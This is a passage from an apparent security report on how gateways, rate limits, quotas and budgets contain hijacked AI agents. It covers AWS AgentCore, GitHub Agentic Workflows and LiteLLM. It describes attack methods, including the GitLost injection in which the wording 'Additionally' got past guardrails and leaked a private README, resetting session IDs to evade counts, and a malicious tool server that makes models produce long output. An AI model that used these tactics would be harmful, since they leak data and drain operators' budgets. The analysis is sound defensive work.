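Rate limiting can also fail while the service is running, because the gateway allows a request if it can't work out the value of a dimension key. For example, a limit might set the rate to zero for certain roles, but an agent using its own token may have no role claim. A catch-all entry probably wouldn't help, because there is no value for the asterisk to match. This failure could go unnoticed for months, since the agent's calls all succeed.

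Unexpected values cause a similar problem. In AWS's example, the role claim is a list, and each combination of roles needs its own entry. There are entries for Basic, Advanced, and Advanced with Beta, but none for Basic with Beta. An employee with that combination matches no entry in the limit that protects Claude Fable 5, so the gateway doesn't apply the limit. The company would have to rely on its separate access policy to keep that employee from using the model.

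Another weakness is that a new rate takes up to 30 seconds to reach the servers that enforce it. An operator who sees an attack and sets the rate to zero may therefore be too late to prevent the damage, given that the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

When the rate is zero, the gateway replies with a 429 and a suggested wait. In Kamino's test, the wait was 60 seconds, although the request would still be forbidden a minute later. Kamino notes that the standard software libraries for calling models recognise these replies and can retry automatically. A client that keeps retrying every minute will get through if the limiter is ever down for more than a minute. A plain refusal, such as a 403 ("Forbidden"), would not suggest a retry.

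Customers create and delete rate limits through an AWS API, so an agent with administrative AWS credentials could presumably remove the limit. This is another reason to keep those credentials out of the agent's sandbox.

### Failing open and failing closed

A gateway that fails open allows a request when it can't complete the rate-limit check, and one that fails closed refuses it. Each is sensible for some services. Suppose a limiter works 99.9% of the time, so it is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it fails closed, every agent behind it stops for those 43 minutes, even though the services they need are working. If it fails open, the agents keep working, but a hijacked agent has no rate limit during the outage.

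Going 43 minutes without a limit does little harm if the tool searches public documentation, but a script held back only by the provider's cap can copy all of the shop's customer records in three minutes. The attacker doesn't need to predict the outage, because a script that keeps trying will get through as soon as the outage starts.

Refusing requests by default also makes configuration mistakes easier to notice. If the gateway refused every request whose role it couldn't determine, an agent with the wrong kind of token would fail on its first call, and somebody would fix it. When the gateway allows such requests, the mistake causes no error. Saltzer and Schroeder gave this reason for denying access by default.

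AWS says its rate limits fail open "by default", but none of the components it lists for a rate limit (an identifier, keys, entries and a description) changes that behaviour. It presents the limits as a tool for managing traffic and recommends authentication, authorisation and firewall rules for security. Failing open makes sense for traffic management, because a limiter meant to keep a service available shouldn't take it down. But in its announcement, AWS makes the stronger claim that the limits hold however an agent behaves.

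Other systems do the opposite. By default, an agent's sandbox won't start unless Nous Research's credential proxy is running, which is easier to justify for a component that guards keys.

AgentCore's access policies also deny by default. A call goes ahead only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it, so a caller the administrator forgot is refused, whereas under rate limits that caller gets unlimited use. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that customers must treat the language model as an untrusted actor because of prompt injection. A ban on deletions therefore belongs in the policy, with a rate limit at most as an addition.

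AWS offers a log-only mode for testing a policy, in which the gateway records what the rules would have decided but refuses nothing. The policy's ban takes effect only when the customer switches to enforcement. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* for November 2026, companies can now also set rules for a whole organisation that restrict who may call its gateways, based on claims such as the user's ID.

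### Rate limits before permissions

The gateway applies rate limits before access policies, so a call that the policy refuses still counts against the caller's limit.

Suppose Basic users are not allowed to use a payments tool, and a hijacked agent acting for one of them calls it 20 times in a minute. The policy blocks every call, but the calls still count toward the rate limits, so the user has no requests left for permitted work and the group has used 20 of its 100. Five such agents could lock out the whole group, even with all their calls blocked.

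AWS's remedy is to set a rate of zero for callers whom the policy would refuse anyway. The gateway then rejects them at the rate-limit stage without using up the budget of authorised callers. The gateway has to check this zero limit early, so the limit should have at least as many keys as the limits it is meant to protect. This use of a zero limit is safe even though it fails open, because the policy still refuses the call.

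Checking permissions first would avoid the problem, but a flood of forbidden calls would then reach the policy engine, which does more work per call. AWS doesn't explain the order, but protecting the policy engine is a plausible reason. The order also affects troubleshooting because, as Kamino notes, a call that exceeds a rate limit never reaches the policy. A hijacked agent's attempts to use a forbidden tool may therefore be logged as 429s rather than policy refusals.

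### Policies on sequences of actions

Along with rate limits, AWS announced temporal policies, which allow or refuse a call depending on what has already happened in the same session. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, the gateway lets an agent sell shares only if somebody approved a sale of the same stock and number of shares within the past hour. Customers write these policies in Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar that can also count events and add up amounts.

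These rules cover some cases that rate limits can't. An approval rule can stop a single harmful call, such as a deletion, provided the agent can't produce the approval itself. The rules can also look back up to 24 hours, long enough to enforce the shop's daily quota. They are also stricter about missing information, since a request without a session ID produces an error when a temporal policy is in force.

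The main weakness of AgentCore's rate limits is that the caller chooses the session ID. The policy engine checks only events recorded under the same ID, so a new ID starts with an empty history. AWS warns that a count limits activity within a session, not across all of a caller's sessions. A hijacked agent that calls the gateway directly could generate a new ID for every request.

How much this helps the attacker depends on the rule. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes several uses of temporal policies, including a limit on bank transfers and a ban on contacting outside services after an agent has read patient records. An empty history defeats both, but it doesn't defeat rules that require an earlier event.

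| Rule | Effect of starting a new session |
|---|---|
| At most three transfers per session | The agent gets three more transfers |
| No calls to outside services after reading patient records | The agent can send out records it read in the previous session |
| No sale of shares without a recent approval | The gateway refuses the sale until someone approves it again |
| No deployment of new code before the tests have run | The gateway refuses the deployment until the tests run again |

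AWS closes part of this gap for agents that it hosts. When a user's request passes through the gateway to an agent in AgentCore's runtime, AWS puts the session ID in a signed token that lasts 15 minutes and attaches the token to the agent's later calls. The agent can't alter that ID. But if the agent also has a shell and a credential that the gateway accepts, it may be able to call the gateway directly with a session ID it made up. A proxy outside the sandbox could prevent this by setting the session header itself, replacing any value the agent supplied.

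The program that sets the ID also has to decide how long a session lasts. AWS generally recommends a new ID for each conversation, which lets a user start afresh but also resets every count. A stable ID for each user allows a daily limit on transfers, but under the patient-records rule, a doctor who opened one chart in the morning might be unable to send an unrelated message through the agent that afternoon.

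Simultaneous calls can also get around some limits. The engine records the response to an action only when the action finishes, and AWS tells customers to wait for that before making a call that depends on it. A hijacked script could ignore this advice. If a budget rule adds up prices from completed purchases, the script could send twenty purchases at once, before any of them counted. A rule that adds up the amounts in the requests should be safer, because the engine includes the current request when it checks a rule about the same action.

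Tightening a rule during an attack may make things worse for a while. Adding or changing a temporal policy ends every active session, and callers have to start new ones with empty histories. A hijacked agent that had used up its three transfers could then make more under the new rule, so the operator should revoke the agent's credential before editing the policy.

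## GitHub Agentic Workflows: caps on what an agent can write

AgentCore's gateway allows or blocks each call as it arrives. GitHub Agentic Workflows instead holds an agent's proposed changes until the agent has finished, then makes them only if their number is within the developer's cap.

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. People open issues to report bugs or request features, and pull requests to propose code changes. GitHub Actions runs a project's automated jobs, such as tests, in response to events in the repository. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which launched in 2026, adds an AI agent to these jobs. The developer writes the agent's instructions in a text file, and a compiler turns the file into an Actions workflow with fixed permissions. One workflow might answer every new issue, and another might look for missing tests each night and open a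 pull request.

### Keeping credentials from the agent

In an ordinary Actions workflow, every process on the virtual machine can read the same environment variables and configuration files, including any keys they contain. *Under the hood*, GitHub's March 2026 post about the new system's security, assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it has. GitHub therefore runs the agent in its own container and keeps the important credentials in others.

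A firewall sends the agent's web traffic to a proxy that allows only listed domains. Before launching the agent, the setup program gives up its right to change the firewall's rules, according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*. So a hijacked script can't turn off the firewall as easily as it could unset an environment variable.

A separate API proxy holds the token for the language model and forwards the agent's requests to the model's provider, which is a form of credential injection. GitHub warns against relying on this proxy to authenticate code already running in the agent's container. A malicious script could probably use the model at the owner's expense without seeing the token, and those calls wouldn't count toward the caps on writes.

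The agent reaches its tools through an MCP gateway in another container. The gateway starts the tool servers, and only it can access their credentials. The agent reads issues and code through GitHub's own tool server, which is read-only in this system.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft from May, allows a read-only GitHub token in the agent's job, although GitHub's stated aim is an agent with no secrets. If the firewall lets a script reach GitHub, the script could use that token to read a repository directly, but it couldn't create an issue because the token doesn't permit writing. The agent has to propose its changes through the official route, where GitHub can count them.

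As in the Cowork attack, though, a script could use the attacker's own token to write to the attacker's repository if the firewall allows GitHub's API. That write wouldn't count toward the workflow's caps.

### From proposal to published issue

In the specification's example, an agent finds a memory leak and calls a tool named create_issue to report it, with a title, a description and some labels. The tool's server runs in the agent's own job and has no access to GitHub's API. It checks that the request has the right fields, adds it as a line to a file and returns a success message, although no issue exists yet.

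When the agent stops, the workflow uploads the file to GitHub's storage. A threat-detection job downloads it, and a second AI agent checks it for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. This agent can't write to the repository, and GitHub makes none of the changes unless it finishes and passes the file. However, it is also a language model, so an injection in the file could target it too. Developers can add conventional scanners such as TruffleHog, which searches for leaked credentials and doesn't follow instructions in the text.

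Another job, which has permission to write issues but not code or pull requests, then counts the proposals of each type against the developer's cap and cleans the text. Cleaning removes invisible characters, disables commands at the start of the text and breaks unapproved @mentions so that they notify nobody. If the developer has listed approved domains, it also blanks out links to other domains. The job then checks the destination, which by default must be the repository where the workflow runs. If everything passes, the job creates the issue, normally with a footer that links to the run.

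The tool's server and its file are in the same environment as the agent, so an agent with a shell could perhaps add lines to the file directly and skip the check on fields. It still couldn't exceed the cap on issues, because a separate job does the counting and starts only after the agent has stopped. LangChain's run limit is also counted per run, but inside the agent's program.

GitHub also protects the cap from later changes. It hashes the workflow's settings at compilation and checks the hash before the workflow runs, which would reveal if someone had since raised a cap from one to unlimited. This doesn't stop an attacker who controls the repository and can compile a new version.

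An error in this process blocks the write, whereas AgentCore's rate limits let calls through when the limiter fails. Blocking writes is a minor drawback here, since a bug report that appears an hour late rarely does harm.

### A cap per run

The developer sets a field called max, which limits how many operations of one type a single run can carry out. The default is one each for issues, comments and pull requests. The cap is a quota rather than a rate limit. With a cap of three, a run can create three issues within a second, but it can't create a fourth even if it lasts an hour. A token bucket with B = 3 and r = 3 a minute would admit up to 183 issues in that hour.

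GitHub's sample configuration caps issues at three. In one of its examples, the agent proposes five, and GitHub creates none of them. A token bucket with three permits would have let the first three through. GitHub rejects the whole set because carrying out only part of it could leave the repository inconsistent. It can do this only because it waits for the agent to finish. A gateway that answers each call as it arrives has already approved the first three issues by the time it receives the fourth.

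An injection that makes the agent propose hundreds of issues therefore gets none of them filed. But an attacker can ask for just three, and in a public repository anyone can look up the cap in the workflow file. An attacker can also use the rule to suppress real work. If the agent was going to file two genuine bug reports, an injection that adds two more issues brings the total to four, and GitHub discards them all.

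GitHub counts each type separately, so a run that may use all three types can create an issue, a comment and a pull request under the default caps. Zero is not a valid cap, so a developer has to forbid a type by leaving it out of the configuration. If the configuration names no types, the compiler adds permission to create one issue per run, so a developer who wants no issues has to enable another type, such as comments.

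The count restarts with every run, so if one run can make m writes of a given type, n runs can make m × n. Suppose the shop has a public repository with a workflow that answers each new issue with one comment. An attacker who opens 200 issues gets 200 comments. If the workflow could instead create three issues per run, the attacker would get up to 600 new issues.

AgentCore's session counts can also reset, and a hijacked agent may be able to reset them by choosing a new session ID. With GitHub Agentic Workflows, an attacker has to cause the event that triggers a run, though in a public repository opening an issue may be enough.

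GitHub lists repeated runs at the maximum as a threat. It concedes that an agent can still use significant resources within its caps, and recommends monitoring, alerts and quotas. It also lists cascades, in which workflows trigger other workflows. If every run started two more, the tenth round after the first run would contain 1,024 runs, each within its own cap.

To bound the total, the shop needs a second limit on the number of runs. If a token bucket admits at most B + rT runs in time T, the number of writes of one type, W, satisfies

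W ≤ m(B + rT)

With m = 3, B = 5 and r = 10 runs an hour, the bound is 735 issues a day. GitHub can automatically close a workflow's older issues when the workflow creates new ones. This keeps the list of open issues short, but maintainers may already have received hundreds of notifications.

### The GitLost disclosure

On 6 July 2026, Noma Security disclosed an attack that published a file from a private repository in a single comment. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue to a person. The agent read the issue's title and text and replied with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

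Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository and worded it as a request from a vice president of sales who had just met a customer. Outsiders normally can't assign issues, but an automation assigned this one, which started the workflow. The agent fetched the README file, a project's introductory document, from both the public repository and a private one, then posted the contents of both in a public comment. The attacker needed no code, stolen credentials or access to the private repository. Noma ran the demonstration on its own test repositories.

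GitHub's guardrails should have prevented this, but Levi tried variations of the request and found that adding the word "Additionally" led the model to comply. One reader, quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), suggested that the word made the demand look like a continuation of the current task. That is a plausible guess about how the model works.

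The per-run cap doesn't slow this kind of trial and error, because each new issue starts a new run. Limiting the number of runs would slow it on the target's repository. But an attacker can copy a public workflow file into another account and practise there, so Anthropic's point that attackers usually can't rehearse on the target is less reassuring here.

Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *GitLost*. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that there was no code fix and that GitHub had yet to document the problem. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) calls the workflow misconfigured, which puts more of the blame on whoever set its permissions. That is partly fair, since a workflow that answers strangers rarely needs to read every private repository. But GitHub's system allowed the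 workflow to do both, and the checks in its specification mostly concern a comment's content and destination rather than the source of its text.

| Check on the write | Why the comment could pass |
|---|---|
| Type | The workflow's purpose was to post comments |
| Number | It was one comment, and the default cap is one |
| Destination | It stayed in the repository where the workflow ran |
| Cleaning | A README is mostly ordinary text |
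| Threat detection | A README need not contain keys or malicious code |

As in the PocketOS deletion, a single request did the damage, and any lower cap would have prevented the workflow from replying at all. GitHub acknowledged in its specification, published seven weeks before the disclosure, that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits.

GitHub allows 65,536 characters in a comment, including a footer of up to about 500, so a single comment would fit more than 1,000 customer records of 60 characters each. The number of comments matters more for a large theft. To copy 10 million characters of private code, an attacker would need 154 comments, which would take 154 runs at the default cap of one comment per run. A limit of ten runs a day would spread the theft over 16 days, which might save most of the code, but a short confidential document would be public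 after the first run.

### Restricting what the agent can read

Narrower read access would have stopped the leak. If the agent had been able to read only the public repository, it would have had nothing private to post, even if it followed the attacker's instructions.

*GitInject* (2026), a paper on prompt injection in automated software pipelines, uses Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of these prevents an injected prompt from leaking the private data. A workflow that answers public issues has to read what strangers write and reply in public, so access to private data is the easiest of the three to remove.

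GitHub's design focuses on limiting writes. GitHub reasons that separating the agent from write permissions limits the damage from an injection, because an attacker who compromises the agent gains only read access. This protects the repository from vandalism, but the attacker needed only read access to get the private file. GitHub's allowlists for other repositories have the same limitation, because they restrict where a workflow can write, not what it can read.

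According to InfoQ, Noma also recommends restricting permissions, limiting what agents post in public, and sanitising or isolating users' text before the model receives it. Sanitising would probably have helped least. GitHub already converts HTML tags and removes untrusted links from issues before the agent reads them, but Noma's request was in plain English. Isolating the text is also difficult, because the agent was supposed to respond to what the issue asked.

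Some workflows need access to private code, for example to investigate a customer's bug report. For those, a person could review each reply before it appears. GitHub offers a "staged mode" that produces a preview without making changes, but the developer should check who can see the preview, because one shown on a public run page could leak the same text as the comment.

An automatic control would have to connect what the agent has read with where it tries to write. In its March post, GitHub said it would add rules in the coming months based on whether data is public or private and on its author's role. The May specification mentions a policy with settings for repositories, trusted users and a minimum level of trust, but mainly as a way to separate the data stored by runs. A rule that blocked public comments from any run that had read a private repository would have stopped the GitLost comment.

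Such a rule would also have to cover the memory that workflows can keep between runs. To prevent poisoning, GitHub stops less trusted runs from passing stored data to more trusted ones, but allows the reverse. If a trusted run saved notes about private code, a later run that answers a stranger's issue might be able to read them. Because the later run would never have opened the private repository, a rule based only on which repositories that run had read would let it post the notes in public.

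## LiteLLM: token and spending caps, and a compromised gateway

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that can count an agent's calls to the language model, which GitHub's caps on writes don't. A company runs it on its own servers, between its programs and the model providers, and uses it to cap requests, tokens and spending. To do this, LiteLLM has to hold the company's key for every provider, which makes it worth attacking. In 2026, attackers twice published versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials.

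### Virtual keys

The company gives LiteLLM its real keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, and LiteLLM issues virtual keys that work only at the gateway. When an agent sends a request with a virtual key, LiteLLM checks the limits attached to that key and forwards the request with the real key, which is a form of credential injection.

LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* describes limits on requests per minute, tokens per minute and concurrent requests. It also describes budgets, which are dollar quotas that can reset at intervals from a few seconds to a month. An administrator can attach these limits to a key, a user or a team. An agent registered with LiteLLM can also have caps for each session, such as 25 model calls and $5.

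These caps cover calls to language models, not calls to the shop's orders API. The script that copied 90,000 customer records needed only about two model calls, so it would have used almost none of a LiteLLM budget.

According to LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys*, an administrator's key can manage keys, users and teams unless someone restricts the routes it can call. A hijacked agent with such a key could raise its own budget, so the limit would fail Anderson's requirement that it be tamper-proof.

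Other limits share the weakness of AgentCore's session counts because they depend on names that the caller supplies. LiteLLM can apply a default budget to every customer named in a request, even one it has never seen, so a hijacked agent could get a new budget by inventing a name. LiteLLM's session caps may have the same problem. A budget on the virtual key itself closes both gaps.

If a key belongs to a team, LiteLLM enforces the team's budget and ignores the owner's personal one. An administrator who caps each engineer at $50 and then moves their keys into a team therefore removes those caps. To keep a limit on each engineer, the administrator has to set a budget for each team member.

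### Requests, tokens and money

A cap on requests counts every request equally, but providers usually charge by the token. If a model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a short question with 500 tokens in and 100 out costs $0.002. A request that sends 200,000 tokens of documents and gets 10,000 back costs $0.50. Under a limit of ten requests a minute, an agent could spend $28.80 a day on short questions or $7,200 a day on long requests.

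A slow retry loop can stay within the rate limit and still be expensive. Suppose one of the agent's tools keeps failing. Once a minute, the agent's program sends the model the whole conversation, which is 150,000 tokens long, and the model replies with 5,000 tokens that end with another call to the tool. Each round costs $0.35, so the loop costs $504 a day at a tenth of the permitted rate.

| Traffic | Requests a minute | Tokens a minute | Cost per day |
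|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 10 | 6,000 | $28.80 |
| Long documents | 10 | 2,100,000 | $7,200 |
| Slow retry loop | 1 | 155,000 | $504 |

A limit of 200,000 tokens a minute would slow the long documents but not the loop. A tighter limit might catch this loop, but a slower one could stay below it indefinitely. A budget catches the loop because its total cost keeps growing. With a budget of $10 a day, the gateway refuses the loop's 29th request, less than half an hour after the loop starts.

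A spending cap also accounts for the choice of model. If a virtual key works for two models and one costs ten times as much as the other, a token limit allows the same number of tokens on both, so a hijacked agent can run up ten times the bill by choosing the expensive one.

LiteLLM lets a key have several budgets at once, such as $10 a day and $100 a month. With only the monthly budget, a runaway agent could spend all $100 on the first day and lose model access for the rest of the month. The daily budget resets at midnight UTC, so an attacker could still spend $10 just before midnight and another $10 soon after.

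### Counting money before it is spent

Before forwarding a request, LiteLLM estimates the most it could cost and reserves that amount against the budget. It rejects the request if the reservation would exceed the budget. When the actual cost is available, LiteLLM replaces the reservation with that amount.

Suppose a key has $1 left and a script sends twenty 50-cent requests at once. Without reservations, LiteLLM would check each request against the same $1 and forward all twenty, for a total of $10. With reservations, it forwards two. AgentCore's gateway, by contrast, reserves nothing for the reply.

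Reservations don't cover every request. In a batch job, the request contains a file ID instead of the prompts, so LiteLLM can't price the work when the job starts. Some image and audio services have no price per token, and for these LiteLLM checks only the spending already on record. A script that sends many such requests at once could overshoot the budget.

LiteLLM's defaults also favour keeping the service running over enforcing the cap. If the gateway has no database, it logs one warning at startup and then ignores the overall budget. LiteLLM keeps its running totals in Redis, an in-memory database. If Redis restarts with outdated totals, a key may spend past its budget until LiteLLM corrects them. If Redis is unreachable, each copy of the gateway counts separately, so four copies can admit four times the rate limit.

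Unlike AWS, LiteLLM documents settings that make these checks fail closed. With them on, the gateway returns a 503 ("Service Unavailable") error when it can't verify the spending or the rate. The settings are off by default, and the one for rate limits has no effect without Redis.

LiteLLM may also, by default, send a request that exceeds a key's rate limit for one model to a fallback model, where that limit doesn't apply. The agent still gets a normal reply, so the limit can be looser than it looks. An operator who wants the request refused has to turn this behaviour off.

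### A tool server that lengthens the work

An attacker can also make an agent waste money while it does its job correctly. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates such an attack using a malicious MCP tool server.

The attacker starts with an ordinary server and changes only the text that the model reads. The tool keeps its name, but the new text instructs the model to call it in numbered steps and write out a long comma-separated list at each step. The server answers each correct step with a notice to continue. If the model shortens the list, the server requests the full version. The server returns the correct result only after the last step.

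The list serves only to make the model produce tokens. An automated search tried small changes to the wording and kept those that produced long lists without making the task fail.

Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 464 tasks from two collections. Each task normally needed one tool. They measured cost by the number of tokens the model wrote, not in dollars.

| Model and task collection | Tokens per task, normal server | Tokens per task, malicious server | Increase |
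|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 times |
| Seed 32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 times |

In 76 to 96% of tasks, depending on the model and collection, the attack lengthened the work and still left the user with a correct answer. With the normal servers, the models solved 84 to 100% of tasks. A user would usually have little reason to complain.

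The title refers to the cap on the length of a single reply, which Zhou and colleagues set at 16,384 tokens. An attacker who can make an agent produce n replies, each capped at M tokens, can push the total up to n × M. The attack used about six tool calls, for a maximum of 98,304 tokens, and the highest average they measured was 90,298. An ordinary task with one tool needs two model requests, one to call the tool and one to answer. The attack needs about seven, so a limit of ten requests a minute would not stop it.

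Filters for unnatural text failed to detect the attack. Models that reviewed the agent's behaviour flagged the attack less than 3% of the time, probably because the extra steps looked like part of the tool's procedure. Caps on tokens and tool calls limited the cost but didn't reliably stop the attack, which used as much of the allowance as it could.

A cap that prevents a high bill can also cause an outage. At $10 per million output tokens, and ignoring input, the attacked Mistral task costs about $0.57, up from less than a tenth of a cent. If the shop's agent used this tool for 1,000 tickets a day, the daily bill would rise from $0.87 to $573. A budget of $10 a day would prevent that, but the agent would stop after 17 tickets and the other 983 customers would get no answer.

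A cap per ticket works better here. If the shop allowed one cent per ticket, the attack could waste at most $10 a day. The affected tickets would fail, but those that didn't use the malicious tool would go through. The cap can be this tight only because a ticket's normal cost is low and predictable, which is less true of a coding agent's tasks.

A company that runs models on its own hardware loses capacity to the attack, which roughly halved the speed of other work on the same machines. Operators may price their own models at zero, and LiteLLM skips budget checks for any model priced that way. These models therefore need limits on tokens and concurrent requests.

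The experiment used a simulated agent, prepared tool results and fairly old models, so the multipliers may differ in current products. Request limits are weak whatever the exact figures, though, because a few long replies can cost more than many short ones.

### The stolen Gemini key

A thief with a provider's key can run up charges without hijacking an agent. In February 2026, somebody used a small software company's key for Google's Gemini models to run up $82,314.44 in charges in 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. The company normally spent $180 a month, an amount the thief spent about every six minutes.

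The account comes from a Reddit post by one of the company's developers, and nobody seems to have independently confirmed it. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, describes a team of three in Mexico and dates the theft to 11 and 12 February. According to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup*, Google reportedly cited shared responsibility, under which Google secures its cloud and customers protect their own keys.

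A budget in a LiteLLM gateway would have counted none of this if the thief had the Google API key itself, because the calls would have gone straight to Google. A script can avoid limits in an agent's program through the same gap. The owner of a Brazilian tyre shop described this gap in a forum post, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, after a bill of about $14,000. According to the post, which is also unverified, Google's budgets sent alerts but didn't stop the spending.

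If the thief had stolen a virtual key with a budget of $20 a day, the loss would have been at most about $60, even if the 48 hours touched three calendar days. If the gateway had been on a private network, the thief couldn't have used the key from outside.

### The two compromised releases

Virtual keys help only while the real keys stay secret, and a gateway stores all the real keys in one place. Christopher Jess of Black Duck, an application security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that this makes gateways a particularly valuable target. LiteLLM itself has been attacked.

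On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the Python Package Index (PyPI). According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available from 10:39 UTC for about 40 minutes, until PyPI quarantined them. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) reports 95 million LiteLLM downloads in the previous month. That rate implies about 88,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though many of them would have been of older versions.

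The malicious code searched for passwords, cloud credentials and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers. It also searched environment variables, where LiteLLM's sample configuration puts the keys for model providers. It then encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that looks official but has no connection to LiteLLM. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the release could also spread through Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers.

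The maintainers believe the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner they used when preparing releases. They told anyone who had installed either version to treat every credential on the machine as stolen and replace it. The advice applied to more than gateways, because other software, including some agent frameworks, automatically installs LiteLLM as a library. Some of the people affected may not have known they were using it.

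LiteLLM rebuilt its release system after the attack, but another malicious version appeared in October. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces the October attack to May, when the company accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company noticed and removed the file but didn't revoke the key. Five months later, an attacker used the key to get into the tool and found a token that gave them control of all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories.

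The October version stayed on PyPI for about two hours. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, but the number of victims may be smaller because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to find out which AI models they gave access to.

A thief with those credentials can call the models directly, so the gateway's budgets no longer limit what the thief spends. But spreading the keys across many agents wouldn't necessarily have protected them, because the malicious package could steal credentials from any machine that installed it. The case for a gateway depends on the company guarding that one machine more closely than it could guard fifty.

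### Attacks on running gateways

An attacker can also take over a gateway that runs a legitimate copy of LiteLLM. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* covers two flaws that the security company Check Point disclosed on 13 October. One was a missing permission check that let any user change the gateway's settings and eventually run code on it. The other let a user redirect the gateway's outgoing requests, which included the providers' keys, to the attacker's server.

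These flaws matter for prompt injection because the attacker needs only an ordinary account on the gateway, and a hijacked agent's virtual key might be enough. The agent could then remove its own spending cap or steal the real keys. LiteLLM fixed both flaws in version 1.83.9.

Attackers have been looking for gateways like these. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* (2026) reports that the security company GreyNoise set up a decoy AI system and recorded 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Some attackers asked harmless questions, such as how many states the US has, to find out which models they could use.

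By autumn 2026, AI agents were doing some of this searching. Moses (2026), on Amazon's security blog, describes requests that the company's decoy servers captured between 3 October and 5 November. The requests came from agents running on ARTEX, an open-source tool that tests a system's security by attacking it. They contained the agents' working notes, so Amazon could read the agents' instructions.

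In the largest campaign, the agents looked for exposed AI applications, extracted their keys, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. The agents then used the stolen keys to pay for the model calls they needed to find more keys. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the notes listed hundreds of targets, including LiteLLM gateways. Amazon cautions that the attackers didn't necessarily break into all of them, and the notes are weak evidence of success because language models can misreport their own results.

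The attackers often used simple methods. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* (2026) lists default administrator passwords, unfinished installations and exposed configuration files, as well as known software flaws.

Columbus Post also describes a related incident, investigated by Cloudflare, in which attackers used a token with no rate limit to send about 400 requests for database copies in an hour. A typical limit might not have helped. The shop's token bucket admits up to 620 requests in an hour, so all 400 could have passed if the attackers had spread them out. A single successful copy might also have contained the whole database.

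### Making the gateway a smaller target

One reply to the objection is to use keys that expire quickly. In October, the attacker took up to four and a half hours to start testing stolen credentials. Keys that lasted an hour would mostly have expired by then, whereas keys replaced every month would still have worked. LiteLLM sells automatic rotation of virtual keys, but this doesn't replace the real keys behind them. Short-lived keys also give little protection while malicious code is running on the gateway, since it can steal each new key. And a company has to revoke any key that leaks before it expires, which LiteLLM failed to do in May.

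A company can also run separate gateways. The shop could use one for the support agent, which reads text from strangers, and another for its programmers. An attacker who took over the first would get only the keys stored there. Each gateway should have its own provider key, with a spending cap set at the provider if one is available, because that cap still applies when a thief bypasses the gateway. Separation helps less against a malicious release, since both gateways might install it.

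Pinning the package (installing an exact version instead of the latest one) protects against that. LiteLLM's official container image pins its dependencies, and the maintainers say that customers who used it escaped the March attack. But a pinned version keeps its flaws. In March, LiteLLM recommended version 1.82.6 as safe, and a company that stayed on it was still exposed in October to both flaws Check Point disclosed.

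Waiting a day before installing each new version would have avoided both malicious releases, since neither stayed on PyPI for more than about two hours. The company would need an exception for urgent security fixes, which somebody would have to check by hand.

The administration page shouldn't be on the public internet, where automated scanners can find it and try default passwords. LiteLLM's paid version can restrict access to particular network addresses, and an ordinary firewall can do the same. This doesn't stop a hijacked agent, which is already inside the network and needs to reach the gateway to do its work, so the agent's virtual key should work only for model calls. Check Point advises companies to confirm that limited users really are limited. The shop can do this by trying to raise the agent's budget with the agent's own key.

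The gateway also needs its own egress rule. It only has to contact a few model providers, so a firewall can block every other destination, including the address that received the stolen credentials in March. Malicious code could still upload the keys to the attacker's account at an approved provider, as in the Cowork attack, unless the firewall also checks which account receives the upload.

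## Alerts from gateway traffic

A hijacked agent behind a gateway with B = 20 and r = 10 a minute can copy the shop's 90,000 customer records in 178 minutes at 50 records a request. That gives someone nearly three hours to stop the agent, but only if they find out about the theft. The shop can build an alarm from the gateway traffic data that AgentCore publishes, although some of the most useful data is off by default and no single source contains all of it.

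### What AgentCore records

The simplest data are the metrics, which the gateway sends in one-minute batches to CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service. According to AWS's *AgentCore generated gateway observability data*, Invocations counts all requests, Throttles counts those refused with a 429, and UserErrors counts other errors in the 400s, such as a rejected token. The shop can break these counts down by tool but not by user. It can therefore tell from a jump in Throttles that something is sending too many customer searches, but not whose agent it is.

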